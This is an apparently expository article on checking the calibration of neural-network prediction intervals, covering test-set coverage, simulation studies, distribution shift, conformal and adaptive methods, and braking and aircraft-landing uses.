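Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, argues for checking calibration by counting how often the prediction interval contains the true value. The 33 datasets contained standard deviations but no intervals, so Pernot used the range ±1.96σ around each prediction. A family of heavy-tailed distributions fitted most of the z-scores (errors divided by predicted standard deviations) well, and for that family the range contains 94.5% to 95.5% of values unless the tails are extremely heavy. Pernot could use this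 test on 23 of the datasets, and 18 passed. In the five that failed, the range contained slightly too many true values, at most 97%. When Pernot divided each of the 18 into 20 groups by predicted uncertainty, few groups failed.

This shortcut works only near 95%. At one standard deviation, none of the 33 datasets had the coverage a bell curve would give. Converting standard deviations to intervals also left ten datasets untestable. If a method outputs intervals directly, as quantile regression and conformal prediction do, counting how many observations fall inside them requires no assumption about the tails.

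Counting misses is reliable because it ignores their size, but this is also its main weakness. A target 1 cm outside its interval counts the same as one 50 m outside. Where large misses are dangerous, developers need to examine the sizes of misses separately, even if no average of those sizes is stable.

### What a test set cannot show

*How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) argues against judging uncertainty estimates by coverage or likelihood on a single test set. Good average coverage can hide intervals that are too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. Likelihood also improves when predictions are more accurate. For example, dropout matched or beat two older methods on likelihood in all ten standard datasets, but it also made smaller errors in nine of them, so better uncertainty estimates may not have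 been the reason for its likelihood scores.

Their other objections concern the split between data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Prediction intervals depend on the total, so a mistake in one estimate can offset a mistake in the other. In the distance example with eight training measurements, the noise variance is 4 and the variance of the learned value at a signal of 3 is 2.5. A method that reported 6 and 0.5 would have the correct total of 6.5 and a correct prediction interval, but its nominal 95% confidence interval would contain the true function value only about 62% of the time. Sluijterman and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who only needs predictions for one dataset, but it matters to a scientist who wants the true function, or to anyone who uses model uncertainty to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

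Coverage on one test set cannot check a confidence interval even if someone reveals the true function. Sluijterman and colleagues show this with the model

y = a × x + noise,

where the slope a is the only unknown. Suppose a perfect method gives a 95% confidence interval for a of 1.8 to 2.1. Multiplying both ends by x gives the interval for the true function value at x. If a is 2, that interval contains the true value at every input. If a is 2.2, it misses at every input except x = 0. The share of test points covered is therefore 100% in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment and essentially 0% in the other five. A million test points would not help, because they all depend on the same estimate of a.

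A neural network's errors at distant inputs are less closely linked than this, but they still depend on one shared set of learned parameters. These linked errors matter less for prediction intervals because each new measurement has its own noise, which is often the larger part of the error. Researchers have to use simulations to check a confidence interval, because they need to know the true function and repeat the training many times, and real data allow neither.

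### Checking confidence intervals by simulation

Sluijterman and colleagues' procedure keeps the features of a real dataset and replaces its targets:

1. Fit one model to the real targets and treat its predictions as the true function f. Fit another to the squared errors and treat its predictions as the true noise variance.
2. Simulate new targets for the training cases by adding noise of that size to f.
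3. Train the network on them and construct its intervals at every test input.
4. Repeat the simulation and training 100 times.
5. At each test input, calculate the share of the 100 confidence intervals that contain f(x). For the prediction intervals, use the known noise distribution to calculate the probability that each contains a new target, and average these probabilities.
6. Average the squared difference between these coverages and the nominal level over all the test inputs.

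Averaging over repetitions at a fixed input prevents intervals that are too wide at some inputs from offsetting intervals that are too narrow at others.

They used the procedure to compare dropout with a bootstrap ensemble of 50 networks. On a smooth curve with constant noise and 1,000 training examples, both methods' prediction intervals had close to the nominal coverage in all 100 simulations. But both methods' confidence intervals contained the true value every time at some inputs and hardly ever at others.

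The ordinary test could also make the worse method look better. When the noise varied with the input, nominal 90% prediction intervals from the bootstrap contained 86% of targets on average, against 83% for dropout. But the bootstrap's coverage varied more between inputs, so its average squared difference from 90% was about twice as large. In another experiment, nominal 80% prediction intervals contained 83% of targets with dropout and 87% with the bootstrap. But dropout's confidence intervals became narrower where training data were scarce, while the bootstrap's correctly became wider.

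For a more realistic test, Sluijterman and colleagues simulated house prices from the Boston housing data, with 366 training cases and a nominal level of 80%. The table gives the typical (root mean square) difference from 80% coverage at individual inputs, calculated from the averaged squared differences they reported. Widths are in standardised price units.

| Interval | Method | Typical difference from 80% | Average width |
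|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Bootstrap | 18 points | 0.80 |
| Prediction | Dropout | 17 points | 0.98 |
| Confidence | Bootstrap | 38 points | 0.38 |
| Confidence | Dropout | 20 points | 0.88 |

With 100 repetitions, chance alone would produce a difference of about 4 points for the confidence intervals, so these are real failures. Overall coverage of the prediction intervals was only slightly too high in most simulations, so a developer with one real test set would have seen little wrong with either method.

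The size of the failures may be specific to this simulation. The "true" function came from a random forest, which produces a surface of flat steps. Neural networks tend to smooth over steps, which would add bias that real house prices might not cause. Wibbeke and colleagues also regard the need for a known function as a severe limit on using simulation in practice. A simulation tests how well a method works on problems like the real one, but it cannot certify a particular deployed network. Developers can rely less on one invented function by repeating the simulation with several, including some with sharp bends.

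### A checking procedure

For a network that outputs prediction intervals, developers could proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, fix the nominal level, the groups that matter and the smallest shortfall worth detecting. Collect enough cases to detect it in each group, which means about 200 per group for a drop from 95% to 90%.
2. Split the data by obstacle or journey, not by frame, and keep the test cases out of training, tuning and calibration.
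3. Count the hits and give a Wilson error bar. Also count misses below and above the interval separately. If a 95% interval is meant to leave out 2.5% at each end, 1,000 cases should give roughly 15 to 35 misses on each side.
4. Repeat the count within each group and for narrow and wide intervals, with error bars widened for the number of tests. Then train a classifier to predict misses, and examine any pattern it finds on new cases.
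5. If the network predicts standard deviations, calculate the z-scores and a reliability diagram. Remove the few largest errors and recalculate. If the verdict changes, rely on the counts.
6. List the largest misses in metres and look at those cases individually.
7. Compare methods by average width or interval score only if they have passed the coverage tests, and use the same test cases for all of them.
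8. If anyone will use the confidence intervals, or the split between data and model uncertainty, run simulations with a known function and repeated training.
9. If any of these results lead to a change in the network or its intervals, repeat the coverage tests on fresh cases.

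## Whether calibration survives a change of conditions

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only when new cases come from the same population as the calibration set. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or calibrated a network and those in which people use it. A car's network calibrated in one city in summer will later process data from other streets, other weather and an ageing sensor. Calibration often fails after large shifts, and how much of it developers can restore depends on what has changed.

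### Three changes and where the proof fails

The conformal proof relies on exchangeability, which makes the new error equally likely to have any rank among the calibration errors. Each of the three changes below invalidates this step for a different reason.

The mix of scenes can change. This is called covariate shift if the distribution of the features changes while the relation between features and target stays the same. In the earlier fog example, intervals of ±5.15 m contained 99% of distances in clear scenes and 59% in fog, or 95% overall when a tenth of scenes were foggy. If half the scenes are foggy, coverage falls to 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 59% = 79%. Errors in fog are no larger than before, but there are more of them, so a new error tends to rank too high among the calibration errors. If it snows and no calibration scene contained snow, the calibration errors provide no information about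 how large the new errors will be.

**The relation between signal and distance changes.** Suppose a garage refits the sensor at a different angle, and the obstacles that produce a given signal are now 3 m farther away than before. The signals themselves look the same. With 2 m of noise, the old ±3.9 m interval now contains only 68% of measured distances, because the errors have shifted by 3 m at every input.

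**The sensor becomes noisier.** When the sensor noise doubled from 0.75 to 1.5 in the earlier example, the coverage of the old 95% intervals fell to about 86%. The obstacles and their true signals stayed the same, but the network receives only the readings, and both the distribution of readings and the relation between reading and distance changed.

### The 2023 benchmark

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested ten methods on 12 datasets of small images, with one number to predict per image. In ten of the datasets, four of them medical, the training and test data differed in distribution. The other two had no shift. Five methods always gave an interval: constant-width conformal prediction, quantile regression, a single mean-and-variance network, and ensembles of networks with and without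 a variance output. The other five could abstain from predicting.

Before testing, Gustafsson and colleagues adjusted every method's intervals to contain exactly 90% of the targets in a validation set, using the conformal correction for learned quantiles. The validation images came from the same source as the training images. The table gives coverage on the test images for three of the methods.

| Target | What differs in the test images | Conformal, constant width | Quantile regression | Mean-and-variance ensemble |
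|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | nothing | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Number of cells | counts of 1–200, not 50–150 | 55% | 52% | 59% |
| Angle of a chair | nothing | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Angle of a chair | 0–90°, not 15–75° | 62% | 66% | 62% |
| Brain tumour size | other scans, split at random | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| Skin lesion size | Australia, not Austria | 71% | 72% | 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | another institution | 84% | 68% | 55% |
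| Volume of a heart chamber | full, not contracted | 60% | 71% | 80% |
| Area of buildings | rural Austria, not two US cities | 64% | 76% | 81% |
| Wealth of a region | other African countries | 87% | 82% | 87% |

Without distribution shift, all ten methods had coverage close to the nominal 90%. With shift, all of them became highly overconfident on many of the 12 datasets, and none was close to calibrated on every dataset. Gustafsson and colleagues warn that conformal guarantees can create a false sense of security when nobody examines the assumption behind them. They also widened the range of test targets in steps, and coverage fell at each step. Results at nominal levels of 80% and 95% were similar.

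On the chair images, intervals from the five methods that never abstained apparently missed almost every test angle outside the training range. Two-thirds of the test angles lay within that range, so intervals that contained 90% of those and none of the others would have 60% coverage. The five methods had 61–66%.

Some of these shifts are harsher than a hospital would normally meet, such as training a heart model only on contracted hearts and then using it on full ones. But coverage also fell under more realistic shifts, to as low as 71% when the skin images came from a different country and 55% when the tissue samples came from a different institution. The small shortfall for brain tumours could be due to chance, since the 6,252 test images are slices of only about 90 scans.

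### What later studies add

An earlier study, *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2020), found the same pattern in classification. Coverage fell as test images were rotated, moved or corrupted by larger amounts.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (October 2026) ran the most thorough recent test in regression, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, at a nominal level of 95%. Under mild shift, the test cases came mostly from one end of the training range. Under severe shift, they lay beyond that range, or came from a new type of engine fault or a different season. The table shows average coverage for some of the methods. A Gaussian process is a model that assigns probabilities to smooth functions and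 usually becomes less certain far from its training data.

| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 46% |
| Conformal, constant width (trees) | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Conformal quantiles (trees) | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% |

Average coverage under mild shift looks tolerable, but for most methods, coverage in the worst subgroup was a further 5 to 10 percentage points lower. On three datasets, that subgroup was the one farthest from the training data. Under severe shift, the kind of change mattered more than the method. Average coverage was 46% on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the two where the relation between inputs and outputs had changed.

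The Gaussian process did best partly by giving very wide intervals. With its default settings, it covered every severe-shift case in a ship dataset, but its intervals were twice as wide as the target's whole range. Tuning on the original data did not reliably help, since validation cases from the old conditions cannot show how a model behaves beyond them. Tuning cut the conformal version's coverage on the ship dataset from 100% to 54% but raised it from 25% to 72% on another.

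*SteelAgent* (2026) reports an even larger loss of coverage. On data from a source left out of training, nominal 90% conformal intervals for the strength of steel contained only 37.6% of the measured values. The model used boosted trees, which predict a constant beyond their training range, so a neural network might have done better or worse.

In *Bayesian Scattering*, Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026) partly revise the 2023 result. They reused the skin, tissue and wealth data, but computed image features with a fixed formula or a pretrained network and fitted a Gaussian process to them. With the full skin training set, the coverage error was between 0.06 and 0.10, and on the tissue and wealth data it was at most 0.03. An ensemble trained from scratch on 1,000 skin images had an error of 0.49.

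That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the ensemble had less data and no conformal correction. A fairer comparison gave both methods the same fixed features. The ensemble's predictions were slightly more accurate than the Gaussian process's, but its negative log-likelihood on the skin images was 18.6, against 1.34 for the Gaussian process (lower is better). So the model fitted to the features matters as well as the features. Coverage alone also makes a method look better than it is here. A baseline that predicted the same distribution for every skin image had a coverage error of only 0.03, though its predictions were much less accurate.

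The 2023 finding therefore still holds in late 2026. Better features and Gaussian processes can limit the loss on some real shifts, but none of these studies found a method that always gives an interval and keeps its coverage under severe shift.

The way developers split their data can also create a shift. Lawal and colleagues calibrated constant-width intervals on readings from aircraft engines that the model had already seen in training. Coverage on new engines was 90%, compared with 96% when they set aside whole engines for calibration, because the model's errors on familiar engines were too small to represent its errors on new ones.

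### Whether model uncertainty gives a warning

Many researchers expect model uncertainty to reveal a shift. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library, argues that model uncertainty should be higher for inputs from a distribution the model has never seen, because they are the typical case of ignorance. The usual test mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measures how often an unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one.

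There is good evidence that model uncertainty often rises on unfamiliar data. In Kendall and Gal's depth experiment, it rose on indoor scenes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images more reliably than two other measures of model uncertainty, though the ranking of these measures can depend on the shift and the test set-up. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that ensembles consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods at this task. Under the severe shifts that Lawal and colleagues tested, the ensemble gave wider intervals where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65.

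However, intervals can be ranked correctly and still be too narrow. The same ensemble's intervals contained only 60% of targets, because its members disagreed more where they were wrong, but not by enough. Multiplying the widths by a constant might fix this, but finding the constant would probably require targets from the new conditions.

In other cases the networks agree but are wrong. For the tissue images, Gustafsson and colleagues set a limit on ensemble disagreement that 95% of the validation images passed. Of the images from the new institution, 95% also passed, so disagreement did not reveal the change. The intervals for those that passed contained only 56% of the targets.

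Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found similar agreement among networks that work on graphs, such as road maps. When an ensemble estimated traffic speeds on roads without measurements, its uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes peaked at roads in the training data. The ensemble scored worse on log-likelihood than a constant prediction with a constant variance. On two other datasets, the ensemble had only a small advantage over a single network, and deliberate shifts did not increase it. Vieira and colleagues attribute the agreement partly to averaging over neighboring points, which pushes all the networks towards similar smooth functions.

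*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the more fundamental objection that model uncertainty falls even for unfamiliar inputs as familiar data accumulate, because the posterior over the parameters narrows. The straight line in the distance example shows this. At a signal of 9, far outside the training data, the formula given earlier puts the variance of the learned value at 18.5 with eight training examples and 0.185 with 800, even if none of the added examples is near 9. If the true relation bends beyond a signal of 5, the line's predictions there will be wrong despite their low model uncertainty.

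This argument is strongest for rigid models. Many flexible functions can fit the same 800 examples and still diverge at 9, so an ideal measure of model uncertainty would stay large there. But five networks trained in the same way may not diverge, as the tissue images show.

No such measure can detect that the sensor was refitted, because the network receives the same signals as before and returns the same predictions with the same uncertainty, even though every obstacle is 3 m farther away.

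### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the mix of scenes has changed, developers can give each calibration case the weight

w(x) = (frequency of x in the new conditions) / (frequency of x in the calibration set)

and use a weighted version of the conformal rule. When the foggy share rises from 10% to 50%, clear cases get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and foggy ones 0.5/0.1 = 5, so a foggy case counts nine times as much as a clear one. The half-width grows from 5.15 m to about 10.3 m, and coverage returns to 95%. It is still uneven, with nearly 100% in clear scenes and 90% in fog.

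The method requires that the relation between features and target stay the same, that the calibration data include every kind of case that will occur, and that the weights be known. In practice, developers estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires new inputs but not their targets.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the fog example, 1,000 calibration cases have an effective sample size of 360. The total weight also includes the new case's own weight. If that exceeds 5% of the total, the method returns an infinite 95% interval, which amounts to making no prediction.

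Lawal and colleagues tested whether weighting conformal quantiles maintains coverage when conditions change. On six datasets with mild shift, weighting raised average coverage from 91% to 95% and worst-group coverage from 83% to 92%, counting only the cases with a finite interval. On the three smallest datasets, weighting gave no finite interval for 26%, 54% and 76% of cases. Using the exact weights made such cases slightly more common overall, so error in estimating the weights was not the cause.

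Under severe shift, the method abstained on 98% of cases in the five extrapolation datasets, which is right when no calibration case resembles the new ones. The intervals it did give were not always reliable. For concrete older than any in the training data, it gave intervals for about eight cases per run, and these contained 67% of the true strengths.

### Updating the level from recent misses

When true values keep arriving, developers can adjust the intervals without knowing what has changed. Lawal and colleagues point to adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value that changes after each case:

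new working value = old working value + γ × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last target fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size.

Take α = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and a working value that starts at 0.05. With many calibration errors from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 m, the interval is ±3.92 m. If the next distance falls outside, the working value becomes

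0.05 + 0.01 × (0.05 − 1) = 0.0405.

The next interval therefore has a nominal level of 95.95% and a half-width of 4.10 m. If the distance had fallen inside the interval, the working value would have risen to 0.0505 and the half-width would have shrunk to 3.91 m. One miss lowers the working value by as much as 19 hits raise it, so the changes cancel out when 5% of the intervals miss.

On the refitted sensor, the old interval misses about a third of the time. With this method, five misses in a row would lower the working value to 0.0025 and widen the interval to ±6.0 m, which contains about 94% of the new distances. Intervening hits would slow this slightly. A sixth consecutive miss would push the value below zero, and the method would return infinite intervals until enough hits had brought the value back up.

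The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

share of misses = α + (first working value − last working value)/(γT).

The working value cannot fall below −0.0095, because once it is negative the intervals are infinite and cannot miss. Over 1,000 cases, the share of misses is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.0595/10, or about 5.6%, however conditions change.

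That requirement applies to the average over time, so a method can satisfy it with intervals that are too narrow during a storm and far too wide afterwards. The method also needs the true value soon after each prediction. A car might get the true distance by driving closer, but a doctor may wait months for a result. Among Lawal and colleagues' datasets, the one from an air-quality sensor calibrated before December seems a natural candidate for such a method. The ensemble's coverage on that dataset dropped to between 77% and 84% and stayed there until March. How few new measurements would have restored it is an open question.

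### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

Another option is to reject inputs that look unlike the training data. Gustafsson and colleagues fitted a density to the network's internal features for the training images, then rejected any new image less typical than 95% of the validation images. The table shows the effect on a single mean-and-variance network with nominal 90% intervals.

| Target | Coverage, all images | Coverage, answered images | Share answered |
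|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells (wider range) | 54% | 89% | 54% |
| Angle of a chair (wider range) | 62% | 90% | 66% |
| Skin lesion size | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | 59% | 60% | 91% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Area of buildings | 70% | 77% | 65% |

Refusal almost completely restored calibration on the synthetic images but helped little on the real ones, even where the network refused many of them. It refused 29% of the heart images and gained two points. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of what is typical.

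Another possible explanation is that refusal depends on unfamiliar inputs being the ones with large errors. In the synthetic sets, an image was outside the training range exactly when its target was, so detecting an unfamiliar image also identified an out-of-range target. Real images can look unusual because of lighting or equipment that does not affect the prediction, and they can look ordinary when the prediction is badly wrong.

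### When the shift is unknown and no targets arrive

Without new targets, no method can guarantee coverage against every possible shift. Suppose a car collects new signals but no distances. The old relation between them may still hold, or every obstacle may now be L metres farther away than that relation implies. The signals are identical in both cases, so any method returns the same intervals. For 95% coverage in both cases, at least 90% of the intervals would have to contain both possible distances and so be at least L metres long, and L has no upper limit.

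Developers can guarantee a minimum level of coverage if they assume a limit on the shift. Lawal and colleagues cite a bound on the loss of coverage that depends on the distance between the old and new distributions. In the fog example, 40% of the probability moves from clear scenes to foggy ones, so coverage can fall by at most 40 points, from 95% to 55%. It actually falls to 79%. But developers have to know the limit in advance, and they cannot learn it from old data.

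Physical knowledge can limit an interval in a different way. If the sensor detects nothing beyond 60 m, an interval from 0 to 60 m always contains the distance to an obstacle it has detected, but is too wide to help with braking. Lawal and colleagues also suggest using known trends, such as the fact that a certain quantity can only rise with speed.

A few new measurements can be more useful than either. After the garage refits the sensor, the average error over ten measured distances would be close to 3 m, and noise would typically shift that average by only about 0.6 m, so ten measurements are enough to see that something is wrong. It would still take about 200 to confirm that the corrected intervals have 95% coverage rather than 90%.

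## The argument for calibrated intervals in safety-critical tasks

A system is safety-critical when its errors can injure or kill people. The argument that such systems need calibrated prediction intervals has five premises:

1. A single predicted number hides errors whose costs are unequal.
2. A safety rule can act on a bound, meaning one end of an interval, instead of on the prediction.
3. The rule fails as rarely as intended only if the interval is calibrated.
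4. Calibration found in testing holds in use.
5. Knowing the source of the uncertainty helps people choose a response.

The fourth is the weakest, and the third needs rewording before it is true.

### Errors with unequal costs

A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 23 m to stop. Suppose it starts to respond when the network's predicted distance to an obstacle falls to 23 m. The car stops with 2 m to spare if the obstacle is really 25 m away, but hits it if the true distance is 21 m. If the prediction errors are symmetric around zero, the car brakes too late about half the time.

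Stopping distance has the same problem. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates 12,000 emergency stops behind a stationary vehicle, from speeds averaging 30 m/s (108 km/h). The mean stopping distance is 79.2 m, and a car that starts braking at that distance has about a 47% chance of a collision. To lower the chance to 1%, the car has to start braking 31.9 m earlier.

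Because braking too late is worse than braking too early, it makes sense to subtract a safety margin from the predicted distance. A fixed margin is enough if errors are about the same size everywhere, and the network needs to provide an interval only if they vary from scene to scene. The ensemble described earlier predicted 30 m in both a familiar and an unfamiliar scene, with 95% intervals of ±4.2 m and ±11.8 m. A fixed margin of 4.2 m is right in the familiar scene, but in the unfamiliar one the obstacle would be nearer than the margin allows about 24% of the time instead of 2.5%. A margin of 11.8 m would be safe in both scenes, but the car would brake 7.6 m sooner than necessary in the familiar one.

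### Braking on the lower limit

Under the rule in the second premise, the car brakes when the lower limit of the distance falls to the stopping distance. The predicted distance is 30 m in both scenes, but the lower limit is 25.8 m in the familiar scene and 18.2 m in the unfamiliar one. With a stopping distance of 23 m, the car brakes only in the unfamiliar scene.

The rule treats the stopping distance as known, but the simulated emergency stops suggest that it shouldn't. If the simulated stopping distances roughly follow a bell curve, the extra 31.9 m implies a standard deviation of about 14 m. Adding a 2 m error in the measured distance to the obstacle would increase the required margin by only about 0.3 m, so even perfect distance intervals would hardly change when the car should brake. The simulation probably overstates the variation in stopping distance, because about half of the variance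 comes from treating the car's own speed as uncertain by 2 m/s, and a real car can measure its speed more accurately.

Some systems use a stated uncertainty without computing any bound. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a landing system in which a network locates the runway in camera images and passes its output to a Kalman filter. The filter combines measurements, giving more weight to those with a smaller stated variance. The paper therefore treats calibrated uncertainty as "a functional requirement rather than a diagnostic add-on".

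Suppose the error in a camera's height estimate has a standard deviation of 4 m but is reported as 1 m, while another instrument's is correctly reported as 2 m. A filter that combines the two estimates weights each by the inverse of its reported variance, so the camera gets 80% of the weight. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of 3.2 m, which is worse than the 2 m from ignoring the camera. If the camera's error were reported correctly, the combined figure would be 1.8 m.

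### Error bounds for landing an aircraft

Unlike a car, an aircraft on approach cannot stop when its error bound is too large, so the crew switches to other instruments. While a satellite navigation receiver is running, it computes a protection level, which is an upper bound on its position error that should hold with a very high probability. If the protection level exceeds a preset alert limit, the system counts as unavailable.

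Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, extend this method to a camera and a neural network. The network finds known points on the runway, such as its four corners, and gives a standard deviation for the position of each in the image. A solver then works out where the aircraft must be for the points to appear there. The protection level for each direction is

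(largest error from a fault that could go undetected) + (multiplier × standard deviation from ordinary noise).

The first term distinguishes a protection level from an ordinary prediction interval. A fault here is a gross error, such as mistaking another mark for a runway corner. Because the solver has more measurements than unknowns, a misplaced corner usually makes the points inconsistent with any possible view of the runway, and a test on the remaining discrepancies can detect it. The method searches for the fault that would shift the estimated position most while changing the test statistic least.

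In the simulations, the total allowed risk was 1 in 100,000, with half of it assigned to ordinary noise. For a bell curve, that half corresponds to a multiplier of about 4.6 on the standard deviation, compared with 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table gives the protection level along the direction of the runway, with errors of one pixel in each image coordinate.

| Distance to runway | Points located | Aircraft's orientation | Protection level |
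|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | estimated from the image | over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | known from other instruments | under 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | estimated from the image | over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | estimated from the image | about 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | estimated from the image | under 26 m |

A bound of 400 m at a distance of 1 km is of little use for landing, so a system that located only the four corners would probably be marked unavailable much of the time. Locating more points averages out noise and makes faults easier to detect.

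The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. Protection levels are proportional to the pixel noise, so if the network reports half the true standard deviation, the protection level is half as large as it should be. Bruvik and colleagues also assume that each point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault, independently of the others, and acknowledge that nobody has measured this rate for neural networks. Independence is doubtful in one of their examples, where misidentifying a runway edge could move two corners at once. Because there are just four corners, the method can check for only one faulty point at a time.

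### What calibration adds

In 10,000 predictions with calibrated, symmetric 95% intervals, the true distance lies below the lower limit in about 250 cases. If the intervals' real coverage is 80%, this happens in about 1,000 cases, and a user could not detect the difference from the intervals alone.

These figures are upper bounds on how often the braking rule fails, not predictions of crashes. The rule fails only when the stopping distance lies between the true distance and the lower limit. If the obstacle is at 25 m, the lower limit is 26 m and the car needs 15 m to stop, the interval misses the true distance but the car still stops in time.

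The ceiling also depends on the misses being split evenly between the two sides of the interval. With 95% coverage, up to 500 of the 10,000 true distances could lie below the lower limit if none lay above the upper one. This is a realistic risk because a noisy sensor makes the nearest obstacles look farther away than they are. A braking rule therefore needs a separate check of how often the true distance falls below the lower limit.

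Strictly speaking, the third premise is too strong. Safety requires only that the lower limit be too high no more often than stated, and intervals that are wider than necessary also meet this requirement. Calibration avoids the unnecessary braking that these wider intervals would cause.

Developers could also skip calibration and tune the braking threshold directly on outcomes. They could run the whole car in simulation with any score that rises with risk, then pick the threshold that gives an acceptable balance of collisions and false alarms. This is a serious alternative because it tests the outcomes people care about. The advantage of a calibrated lower bound is that it is in metres, so it can be compared with the stopping distance. If a wet road increases the stopping distance from 23 m to 35 m, the same bound still works, whereas the threshold on a score would need tuning again.

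As the fog example showed, average coverage also guarantees little about rare, severe cases. If 100 of the 10,000 predictions concern an obstacle that requires immediate braking, the lower limit could be too high in all 100 and in 150 others, and the total would still be 250.

### From one prediction to a whole drive

A car that makes ten predictions a second makes 10,000 in less than 17 minutes, and even calibrated lower limits would be too high for about 250 of them. Many of these errors would be harmless, and the next reading may correct others before they matter. Errors that persist from one reading to the next would not be corrected so quickly.

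Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, derive a rule for several steps in a row. Their simulated car follows another car and must limit its own acceleration in case the one ahead brakes. It uses 10,000 recorded accelerations of the lead car to set a conformal bound on how hard that car may brake. To keep the chance of a violation within ten steps below 20%, the chance at each step must be at most

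1 − 0.8^(1/10) = 2.2%.

The experiment consisted of 10,000 trials, each with its own calibration set. In at least 85% of trials, at least 80% of the ten-step windows that began safely had to stay safe. One version used the ordinary conformal bound, which achieves the intended coverage only on average over calibration sets. A stricter version used a higher level to allow for calibration sets that happen to give lower coverage.

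| Bound | Lead car's assumed braking | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, right on average | 1.56 m/s² | 52% |
| Conformal, stricter | 2.10 m/s² | 99.97% |
| Worst case | 8 m/s² | – |

The ordinary bound failed because about half of the calibration sets made it slightly too low. The stricter bound fixed this and lowered the car's permitted acceleration by only 0.54 m/s². Assuming the worst case at every moment would have lowered it by a further 5.90 m/s².

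The comparison favors the probabilistic approach, but the simulation is easier than real traffic. It draws a new acceleration for the lead car every hundredth of a second, so hard braking rarely lasts longer than that, while real drivers brake for seconds at a time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not directly cover accelerations that depend on earlier ones or whose distribution shifts. A violation also meant breaking a condition on following distance and speed, which is less serious than a collision. A 20% limit over a tenth of a second could therefore be acceptable in the study, though it would be far too high for crashes.

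Stricter limits require more data. Under the paper's formula, a violation rate of 0.1% per step would require more than two million calibration samples at the same level of confidence. The formula is cautious, and an exact calculation, which also assumes independent samples, gives about 4,200.

Worst-case bounds avoid these problems if someone knows the worst case. In the simulation, the worst case is 8 m/s² by construction. For a real car, tyre grip limits how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, and engineers may prefer this physical bound where a collision would be catastrophic. A neural network's error about an obstacle in a camera image has no such limit, so a second sensor that fails in different ways is often the better safeguard.

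### The price of needless stops

Wide intervals make a car brake for obstacles that it would never have hit. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) measures both unnecessary braking and failures to brake in simulated traffic. Its braking system does not use calibrated intervals, but it faces the same trade-off between these two errors. When another vehicle crossed the car's path, the system commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions and missed the other 24.2%. It also braked in 799 of 71,497 harmless encounters, or 1.12%. When the vehicle ahead braked in the same lane, the system missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions.

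Even a false alarm rate of 1.12% would cause many needless stops on real roads, where harmless crossings vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If one crossing in 100,000 would end in an avoidable collision, then at the simulated rates the car would brake needlessly about 1,500 times for every collision it prevented. Drivers would probably switch such a system off. A sudden stop can also cause a crash with the car behind, although no intervention caused a collision in these simulations.

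The system limits false alarms partly by requiring urgent readings in consecutive scans. Loosening that requirement should catch more collisions but also cause more needless stops, and raising an interval's nominal level has the same effect. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires sharper intervals, which come from better sensors or better predictions rather than from calibration.

### From testing to use

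The fourth premise is false as a general claim. When conditions changed, intervals calibrated to 90% sometimes contained little more than half of the true values. A defender of the argument can restrict the premise to the conditions in which the developers tested the system. The argument then depends on keeping the system within those conditions, or noticing when it has left them.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, accept this limit. They train a network with the mean-and-variance loss to locate runway corners, and its uncertainty estimates are well calibrated on their runway images. They still refuse to rely on those estimates alone, because in unfamiliar conditions the network may be very confident and badly wrong. Their system therefore adds a check to every prediction:

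1. Find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners.
2. Calculate where the corners of the real runway would appear from there.
3. Compare the gaps between these points and the predicted corners with the network's stated uncertainties.
4. Reject the prediction if the gaps are too large to be noise.

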